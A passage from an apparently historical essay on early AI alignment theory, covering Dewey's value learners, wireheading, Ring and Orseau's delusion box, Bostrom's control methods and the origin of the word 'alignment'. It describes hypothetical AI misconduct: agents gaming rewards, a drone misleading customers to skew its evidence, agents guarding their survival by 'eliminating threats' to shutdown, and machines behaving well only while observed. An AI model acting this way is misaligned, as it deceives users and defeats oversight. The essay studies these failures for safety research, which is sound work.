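Fox also suggested that the machine should discount the future at a steady rate. Freeman found that this could make it wait forever. If the machine discounted utility by 10% a year in an economy that grew by 20%, resources that would buy 100 points of utility today would buy 120 next year, which the machine would value at 120 / 1.1 = 109. Since the same would be true every year, it would keep postponing any benefit to the people it was supposed to serve. Freeman had no settled solution and thought that the machine might have to infer how people themselves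 weigh the future.

On 11 December, Peter (2007) made a more general complaint in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog. He thought Freeman had come close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power, but accused him of adjusting parameters until the machine gave answers that matched present intuitions in special cases. Freeman worried, for instance, about whether a machine sent for groceries would pay the grocer. Peter argued that if property rights are good for people, a machine that understands people's utilities will discover this for itself, and that if it discovers something better, people should accept that.

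Peter applied the same reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven should outweigh everything else. Freeman wanted to keep such arguments from deciding how the machine buys apples. Peter suspected people reason badly about tiny probabilities, and that a machine which reached an unexpected conclusion about the wager might be right.

The complaint resembles Yudkowsky's rule that programmers should never turn a means into an end. The complaint is sound if the machine's inferences about people are sound. Peter made it conditional on other checks finding no flaws in the machine, but nobody had such checks. He also admitted that he hadn't found a clear explanation of how the machine would infer utilities from behaviour, though he hadn't read the code. While that step is in doubt, a machine that refuses to pay the grocer is more likely to have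 misjudged people than to have found a better system than property.

### Why Dewey gave up rewards

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a six-page paper for that August's conference on artificial general intelligence, started from Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. After such an explosion, the fate of human values would depend on the goals of the ultraintelligent machines. Dewey quoted Hutter's remark about being useful to humans and asked whether reinforcement learning could produce a machine with that goal.

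Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a goal people share. Designers can try to arrange the world so that the machine gets rewards only by doing useful work. But the machine will do that work only as long as it is the best way to get rewards, and it has an incentive to look for a better one. Dewey concluded that such machines would often pursue goals that conflict with those of their makers.

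His first step was to take the reward out of the formula. An *observation-utility maximiser* ranks its possible actions like this:

Value of action a = Σ P(H | h, a) × U(H)

Here h is the *interaction history*, everything the machine has done and observed so far. H is a complete history that extends h to the final step, and P(H | h, a) is the probability of H if the machine now takes action a and acts as well as it can afterwards. The utility function U gives each complete history a score. A reward maximiser is the special case in which U is the sum of the rewards in H.

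Other choices of U can do better. In the bottle factory, for example, H records any tampering with the crate counter, so a better U can give the false reading no credit. But somebody has to write this better U in terms of the machine's actions and inputs, because H contains camera images and counter readings but no crates.

### Can any machine escape wireheading?

A draft of the paper had already started an argument in April. Tyler (2011), a writer on machine intelligence, recommended it in a Usenet discussion with the same title. Curt Welch, another participant, objected that any real observation-utility maximiser must contain hardware that calculates the expected value and other hardware that picks actions to maximise it. He argued that the second part is then a reward maximiser, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise it can tamper with the first part.

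Tyler agreed that such machines were likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care, but did not think it inevitable. He expected a machine that would predict the consequences of its actions and score them by its present U. Tampering with its calculator would score badly, so the machine would leave the calculator alone, for the reason Omohundro had given. Welch thought prediction on this scale was hopeless, and that a practical machine would repeat whatever had worked best in similar circumstances, as measured by its own internal signal. A machine that learns this way does pursue that signal. Welch's objection therefore applies to the kind of machine he thought people would build, and much less to the kind in Dewey's formula.

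In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, written for the same conference as Dewey's paper, Ring and Orseau examined which goals make an agent deceive itself. They gave four agents modeled on AIXI access to a delusion box, which each agent could program to show it whatever it chose.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | high reward | sets the reward to its maximum |
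| Goal seeker | observations that show it has reached its goal | produces the shortest such observations |
| Prediction seeker | correct predictions of its next input | produces an input that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | avoids constant use of it |

The knowledge seeker is different because it programs whatever the box shows it, so it learns nothing from the box about the world outside. The reinforcement learner uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If r is the average reward it could get without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, the required confidence is at most 1/(2 − r). An agent that could get 0.5 without the box will start using it by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and an agent that could get 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Rewarding the agent well delays the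 problem but doesn't prevent it, because with more experience the agent will eventually exceed the required confidence.

Ring and Orseau's second set of results suggests that a deluded machine may not be harmless. They let the environment read and change the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. The reinforcement learner can collect the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, and under fairly natural conditions it behaves best by acting like an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still receive accurate information about the world alongside its false reward. Ring and Orseau suggested that a goal seeker might look for safety before using the box, by hiding, by negotiating or "by eliminating threats", which would include anyone who might switch the machine off.

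They supported these results with arguments rather than full proofs, and the agents need more computing power than any real machine could have. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. This conclusion concerns only whether an agent pursues its goal in the real world, and the goal of being surprised doesn't account for what the agent's experiments do to people.

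Hibbard's answer to the delusion box, the model-based utility function, works only if the agent's model of the world is accurate. He accepted this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but pointed out that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. He gave the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

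### The value learner

An observation-utility maximiser still needs a person to write U, and Yudkowsky's essays had argued that human values were too complex for that. Dewey replaced the single utility function with a pool of candidates, and had the machine learn from experience how probable each of them is. In simplified notation, a *value learner* ranks its actions like this:

Value of action a = Σ P₁(H | h, a) × [ Σ P₂(U | H) × U(H) ]

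The first sum runs over all complete histories and the second over all utility functions in the pool. The new symbols are:

- P₁, the probability of a history, which is the same as P in the earlier formula;
- U, now any one of the candidates in the pool;
- U(H), the score that this candidate gives to the history H;
- P₂(U | H), the probability that this candidate is the right one, given all the evidence that H contains.

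*Value learners & wireheading*, a post about Dewey's design, illustrates it with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is either at the office or at home, and the drone should go to the right place. Suppose the first candidate utility function, U-office, gives 10 points for a delivery to the office and nothing otherwise. The second, U-home, gives 6 points for a delivery to the customer's home, because the flight is longer and the bread goes stale. The drone initially assigns the two equal probability. It can ask the customer, whose answer is right nine times out of ten.

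| Evidence | Probability of U-office | Probability of U-home | Expected score, office | Expected score, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| Customer says "office" | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.6 |
| Customer says "home" | 10% | 90% | 1 | 5.4 |

If the drone sets off at once, the best it can expect is 5 points. If it asks first, it will hear each answer half the time and can expect 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2 points. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. Dewey added a general formula for this that covers any set of goals and any kind of evidence.

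Dai's objection to Freeman also applies to this example. The drone prefers the office when it has no evidence because U-office offers 10 points and U-home 6. If someone doubled the numbers in U-home, a drone certain of U-home would behave as before, but an uncertain one would expect 6 points from flying to the customer's home and would go there first. Dewey's machine has to compare the candidate utility functions in its pool, as Freeman's has to compare people, and the formula assumes that someone has already put them all on one scale.

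### What counts as evidence

In his April draft, Dewey had claimed that the conditions for successfully building a value learner were "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs. In the published abstract, he goes further and presents value learners as the solution to the problem with rewards, "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence". Most of the difficulty lies in meeting this condition, because P₂ has to specify, for every possible history, how much its events support every possible utility function. The paper gives no method for working this out.

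The machine can't discover P₂ by observation, because it needs P₂ to infer anything about values from what it observes. A customer's answer of "home" is evidence for U-home only because someone decided to treat customers' answers that way. Freeman's earlier and much less well-known proposal was more complete than Dewey's in this respect, since it specifies what the evidence is (everything people do) and how to derive utilities from it (by the simplest joint explanation). One could use Freeman's proposal to fill in P₂, but the result would have the weaknesses that Dai and Peter had found.

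Welch suggested filling it in another way, by implanting sensors in people's brains and having robots maximise the combined reward signal. He saw immediately that the robots could block the signals or send false ones.

The formula can encourage this sort of cheating. It scores each future with the probabilities the machine would assign after seeing all the evidence in that future, so the machine can raise its score by influencing the evidence. Suppose the drone can send a message that reads, "We will deliver to your office unless you reply within ten seconds." Only 5% of customers reply in time, all of them to say "home". If the designers' rule counts silence as the answer "office", the drone's expected score is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5.4 = 8.8 points, compared with 7.2 for an honest question. It therefore sends the misleading message, and nearly half the sandwiches go to the wrong place.

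Under a better rule, silence after such a message would count for very little. The drone would then expect only about 5 points from sending it, and would ask honestly. In general, if P₂ correctly allows for the machine's influence on the evidence, and the machine can't affect which values are right, the machine gains nothing by manipulating what it learns. But designers would need to foresee every form of influence. Some actions, though, do change which values are right. If the drone lured the customer to the office with a false report of a meeting, U-office would be the right function at the time of delivery. Hibbard's machine does the same on a larger scale by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy.

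Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out the conditions under which some types of agent have this motive, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Such an agent is designed to expect to do equally well whichever values it ends up with. For the drone, the designers could add 3.6 points whenever the evidence points to the customer's home. Both messages would then be worth 9 points. The drone would neither gain nor lose by misleading the customer, so it would need some further reason to ask honestly.

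According to LessWrong, value learning is unusual among safety methods because it should work better as machines become more capable, since a better learner will understand people better. This is true if P₂ is right, but if P₂ is slightly wrong, as in the rule about silence, a more capable machine will be better at finding the messages that exploit the mistake.

### Preferences and the reasons for them

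Freeman and Dewey both represented a person's values as a utility function. Later critics of value learning doubted that a utility function describes people's values well. Choices depend on how the options are presented, and some preferences may not exist until a situation prompts them. Suppose Alice will fight for the whole cookie if she has to divide it with Bob, but is just as happy with a cookie made with half the dough if someone offers to bake it specially for her. She doesn't seem to have a fixed utility for cookies that a machine could infer and then satisfy, because what she wants depends partly on what the machine asks her.

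Freeman answered that a machine meant to do what people want has to model them as wanting something, and he invited anyone with a better model to propose it.

One alternative is to model people's reasons as well as their wants. People want most things because they expect them to lead to something else, and a utility function records the wants without these connections. A machine that has watched a man carry an umbrella on every wet day may conclude that he values umbrellas in the rain. If someone then invents a light coat that keeps him perfectly dry, a machine using this utility function will still bring the umbrella. If it had also inferred that he carries the umbrella to stay dry, it could work out that he would prefer the coat, even though he has never seen one. Yudkowsky had similarly proposed in 2001 that a machine learn the principles behind its programmers' moral opinions. Modelling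 reasons makes the inference harder, because the machine has to recover a network of aims and beliefs from the same behaviour, which was already not enough to determine a single list of rewards.

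## How "control problem", "value learning" and "alignment" became the common terms

When Dewey described his value learners in August 2011, the people who worried about advanced AI had no agreed name for their subject. The Singularity Institute still called it "Friendly AI". The present terms came into general use after 2014, mainly through Bostrom, Russell and the institute, which had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Because the terms consist of ordinary words, their earliest uses often have little to do with their present meanings.

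### Bostrom's control problem

"Control problem" is harder to date than the other terms. Engineers had long used it for tasks such as keeping a rocket on course, and Good had written in 1965 about keeping an ultraintelligent machine under control. The AI sense of the phrase may have no identifiable inventor, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it the name of a problem about superintelligence.

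Like Shapiro, Bostrom drew on the economics of delegation. The sponsors of a project to build a superintelligence have to worry that the developers will serve their own interests, which is a principal-agent problem with familiar remedies. The developers face a second principal-agent problem, because the machine may not serve their interests. Bostrom called this second problem the control problem. He thought the usual remedies would often fail, because a machine could behave well under observation and stop once it was strong enough.

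He divided the possible answers into *capability control*, which limits what the machine can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals. The examples below apply his methods to a very capable machine that runs Wiener's bottle factory.

| Method | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | capability | cut off the machine's connections to the outside world |
| Incentives | capability | give it rewards that it can collect only while it cooperates |
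| Stunting | capability | run it on slow hardware, or withhold information |
| Tripwires | capability | shut it down automatically if it orders far too much glass |
| Direct specification | motivation | write out the goal or the rules it must follow |
| Domesticity | motivation | have it want only to run one production line and affect little else |
| Indirect normativity | motivation | have it want what the owner would want if he had thought about it for longer |
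| Augmentation | motivation | start with a mind whose motives are already decent, and make it more intelligent |

The line between capability control and motivation selection isn't sharp, since a reward restrains a machine only if its goals lead it to seek the reward. Bostrom, who had already doubted confinement in 2003, regarded capability control as temporary at best and expected the lasting solution to come from motivation selection. But his term "control problem" covers both, so it includes work on better ways to confine a machine.

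### Two meanings of value learning

In reinforcement learning, learning values means estimating the value function, or expected future reward. The agents that Shapiro and Gervasio called "value-based" learned this way. Their simulated car could estimate every value correctly without learning anything about its passenger, because the designers had already decided what to reward.

In AI safety, "value learning" follows Dewey's usage, in which the machine has to find out what people value. Bostrom's book presented it as one of several answers to what he called the *value-loading problem*, the problem of getting suitable values into a machine. *Superintelligence 21*, an early 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, still described Dewey's paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety.

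The post explains how value learning differs from reinforcement learning through the example of an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner treats it as evidence, as the machine Yudkowsky described in 2001 was meant to treat its programmers' approval. One commenter objected that the owner's word also puts an example into the training data, so a machine could reasonably conclude that hearing the word is the goal. The reply was that this depends on whether the machine takes the word to be a result of friendliness or its cause. That is correct, but the designers must still specify what counts as evidence, a problem Dewey left unsolved.

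Bostrom used "learning" broadly. In one proposal he discussed, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the machine would work out what a particular person would report as his values if a simulation of him had enormous computing power to think with. In Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" proposal, the machine would work out by reasoning alone what a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe values, and pursue that. In both proposals, the designers describe where the right values can be found and the machine has to find them, which involves more than watching people and inferring their preferences.

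The "value learning problem" became a research topic at MIRI in December 2014. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, used the phrase for the problem of designing a machine that learns its operators' preferences and acts on them. It made the old point that a machine can understand its makers' intentions without acting on them, and added a comparison with people, who don't give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

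Soares (2015) developed the topic in *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI announced on 29 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015). Soares considered a machine that learns from outcomes people have labelled good or bad, and found difficulties that Dewey's formula had not addressed.

One problem in value learning is what the labels refer to. Suppose programmers want diamonds and label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four others. The machine then adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its classifier searches the new model for atoms and finds none, so every plan scores zero. If the machine still gives the old physics a 0.01% chance, and under the old physics plan A makes 1,000 diamonds and plan B makes 10, the expected scores are 0.1 and 0.001. The machine therefore chooses plan A because of a theory it considers almost certainly false.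 Hibbard had recognised a similar difficulty when he asked how an agent would find people in a model of the world it had built itself.

Labelled examples leave many things open, so the machine should also notice the gaps and ask about them. But it can't tell which question is most useful if it doesn't yet know what matters. Soares imagined a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether happy-looking things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Chajewska and her colleagues' program could pick the most useful question because it had a list of medical outcomes and a database of earlier patients.

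In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) brought together the two meanings of value learning. He complained that no proposal had satisfactorily defined the human values that a machine was supposed to learn. He suggested that these values are concepts covering situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and that the good or bad feelings attached to them encode the brain's value function. On this view, a machine that learns someone's values would be learning a value function in the technical sense. Sotala called the definition preliminary, and it requires a choice between wanting and liking that neuroscience can't settle. The brain processes the two separately, and an addict may want a drug without liking it. Sotala concentrated on liking because he felt it was closer to what is truly important to people.

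Other names remained in use alongside "value learning". Yudkowsky (2015) used Bostrom's wider term in the title *The Value Loading Problem*, and when MIRI revised its agenda as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, it renamed the value learning section "Value Specification". Both names leave open whether the machine gets its values by learning. Later authors also distinguished kinds of value learning. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* introduces a discussion of whether a machine with unlimited data and computing power could infer a utility function good enough to maximise without restraint.

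### Russell's essay and MIRI's agenda

"Alignment" also appeared before anyone used it as a name for the field. Shapiro and Shachter used "value alignment" in a title in 2002, and Omohundro asked in 2007 how technology could act in alignment with people's values.

In November 2014, Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists and other intellectuals, hosted a debate on "the myth of AI". Most contributors dismissed the danger. Russell answered that they were replying to bad arguments about machines becoming conscious and malevolent, and ignoring better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. He said the real concern was a machine that makes excellent decisions according to a utility function that doesn't match human values.

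He gave a mathematical reason why small omissions matter. If a machine optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between a tomato bed and a hedge, and scores three points for each hour it spends on tomatoes. The hedge gets no time, but only because it competes with the tomatoes for the robot's time. The robot would gain nothing by repainting the shed, so not every omitted variable goes to an extreme.

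Soares quoted this passage in his paper and compared it with a theorem of linear programming, under which the best solution lies at a corner of the range of possibilities. The theorem also shows that mentioning the hedge may not be enough. If the robot scored two points for each hour on the hedge, ten hours on tomatoes would still earn 30 points, while an even split would earn only 25. The designers would have to specify how the value of another hour on tomatoes falls as the bed improves.

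Russell concluded that AI researchers should change their aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this task "the value alignment problem" and thought researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced the passage on its website.

Soon afterwards, in his answer to the 2015 annual question on Edge, Russell connected the problem with his 1998 research. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that the owner finds coffee desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee for itself. A risk-averse robot that started with very broad assumptions about what people might value would consult them at length before doing anything serious. In 2001, Yudkowsky had wanted his machine to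 behave the same way.

Russell acknowledged that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that no one knew how much more harm a small error would do in a more capable machine. He was still optimistic, partly because there is so much evidence about human behaviour and partly because the problem didn't seem harder than learning how the rest of the world works. The second reason is difficult to accept from him, because his own paper with Ng had shown that many different rewards fit a person's behaviour, even when that behaviour is completely known.

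MIRI published its agenda on 23 December, a few weeks after the November essay (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein defined an "aligned" system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and described "superintelligence alignment" as an area of research. They asked how to build a machine that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

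Their case for theory over testing included a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features people thought relevant. The experiment shows that a search can exploit something its designers left out of their tests, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would behave this way.

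Value learning was one of the agenda's six research topics. The others were how a machine should model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about mathematics it hasn't had time to work out, trust a more intelligent successor, and accept correction. So from the start, MIRI used "alignment" more broadly than Russell used "value alignment".

### Who proposed the word

The published documents show that Russell's essay came before MIRI's agenda, but not who suggested the word to whom. The accounts of that are recollections from years later.

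Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before either had used it publicly. Both wanted a replacement for "Friendly AI" and, according to Bensinger, disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Yudkowsky also credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But someone who hosted an event with Russell says they asked him directly and he denied coining the problem's name.

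These accounts may not conflict. Russell could have recommended a phrase he had picked up elsewhere, perhaps from the 2002 paper, though there is no evidence that he had read it. It also matters which name the host asked about, since "the value alignment problem" and "AI alignment" are different phrases.

Bensinger supports his memory with stronger evidence from MIRI's drafts of the agenda, which he says still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. These dates are consistent with a conversation with Russell that autumn. MIRI could also have taken the term from Russell's essay, published that November, unless the drafts changed before it came out.

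The rest of Bensinger's account is less certain. He based a longer version partly on a brief conversation with Yudkowsky, told readers to treat it with caution, and added that Soares had skimmed it and said it didn't quite match his memory. Russell's later choices are also hard to reconcile with the claim that he disliked "control". He went on to speak of "provably beneficial AI", and subtitled his 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He may have changed his mind, or the memory may be wrong.

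### How "AI alignment" spread

According to Bensinger, MIRI deliberately dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that people wouldn't think learning human values was the whole problem. The longer phrase can also suggest that people and machines each have values that need reconciling, but Yudkowsky generally used "values" only for what humanity really cares about.

On Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, Yudkowsky explained why he preferred "alignment" to the alternatives. He thought "control problem" made AI sound like a rocket that was already pointing the wrong way and that people had to wrestle with. He also thought "AI safety" made the work sound like an extra, when nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. The page is dated 2015, but the earliest version cited in later arguments about terminology is from January 2017, so its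 exact wording is poor evidence of what people meant in 2015.

Christiano was still writing about "AI control" in 2016. By 2018 he had renamed his blog *AI Alignment*, and he recalls that Bensinger suggested the new term to him by email. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new research. The Alignment Forum opened in July, and by November researchers at DeepMind were writing about an "agent alignment problem". "Alignment" thus became common about four years after it was first used in the present sense, and sixteen years after Shapiro and Shachter used it in a title.

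The term "control problem" remained in use alongside "alignment". For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed Russell about his book on "the problem of control" for its *AI Alignment Podcast*.

### Good intentions or good outcomes

As the term "alignment" spread, people used it to mean different things. In 2018, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Others used "AI alignment" for the whole task of getting good outcomes from very capable machines.

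A machine can be aligned in Christiano's sense without producing a good outcome, and vice versa. A gardening robot that wants to help but mistakes weedkiller for fertiliser is aligned in his sense, but it kills the plants. A machine that wants only paperclips but gives correct chemical advice while securely confined is not aligned in his sense, yet it produces a good outcome as long as the confinement holds. A machine that faithfully carries out a tyrant's wishes meets Christiano's definition and is disastrous for everyone else.

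Bensinger traces the split in meaning to 2014. By his account, Russell had understood "Friendly AI" to mean a machine with good goals that defers to people, while MIRI meant good behaviour achieved by any means, including confinement. He says each kept their earlier meaning when they adopted the word "alignment". The 2001 definition of Friendly AI refers to what a machine does, not its motives, which supports his account of MIRI's usage. His account of Russell's understanding rests on memory.

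Participants on the Alignment Forum later disputed which meaning of "alignment" came first. One cited Yudkowsky's Arbital page, which defined the subject as developing advanced machines so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and a 2017 document in which Christiano had used "AI alignment" for building systems that robustly advance human interests. Christiano replied that almost everyone in AI thinks their work leads to good outcomes, so the broad definition would include all of AI ethics and much ordinary research on making machines more capable. He also noted that the word suggests pointing a machine in a direction, and that Yudkowsky had used it that way too.

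Christiano's practical objection is strong, because a name that covers nearly all AI research does not help distinguish a field. Historically, though, both the broad and narrow uses appeared early. MIRI's definition changed from one about beneficial goals in 2014 to one about the interests of the machine's operators in its July 2016 agenda.

Bensinger later proposed accepting that "alignment" now refers to several overlapping projects. One is Christiano's. Another is to have a machine safely carry out a few very difficult tasks. MIRI's standard example was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything else strange. The most ambitious project is to build a machine that works out how to make the whole future good, as Coherent Extrapolated Volition was meant to do.

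### What "value alignment" means now

Russell's longer phrase, "value alignment", stayed in use outside MIRI's circle and attracted criticism. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote of "so-called 'value alignment'" and doubted that inverse reinforcement learning could achieve it. They argued that ethical judgement depends on social norms and on what would have happened otherwise, and that simple models of behaviour leave out both. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reports Russell's complaint that an essay in the magazine *Noema* had presented a straw man of what alignment means to the people who work on it.

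McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, tried to settle the meaning of "alignment" by reviewing the literature. Their database search covered papers up to November 2023 and returned 734. After screening these and adding others from the reference lists, they analysed the main parts of 172 papers and read 85 in full. They found that researchers broadly agree on the goal of having machines act in accordance with people's values, but that definitions, where papers give any, are "diverse and often shallow". Some papers treat alignment as coordinating the objectives of person and machine, others treat it as a matter of whether the norms governing a group of agents promote people's values, and others state only the broad goal.

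McKinlay and colleagues date the start of serious publication to about 2015, which agrees with the history of the phrase, but their search method may partly explain the match. They chose their first search terms to find papers on value alignment and human preferences, so they were bound to find fewer from the years when people called the subject Friendly AI or machine ethics. Their timeline shows when researchers adopted the vocabulary more reliably than when the work began. They themselves count Wallach and Allen's 2008 book on machine ethics among the earliest surveys of the subject.

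They define value alignment as a continuing process between people and autonomous agents. The participants express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, while coping with both sides' mental limits and the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition covers much that Russell's phrase left out, but it includes no test for whether a particular machine is aligned. Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" for a property that a designer could prove before the machine started work.
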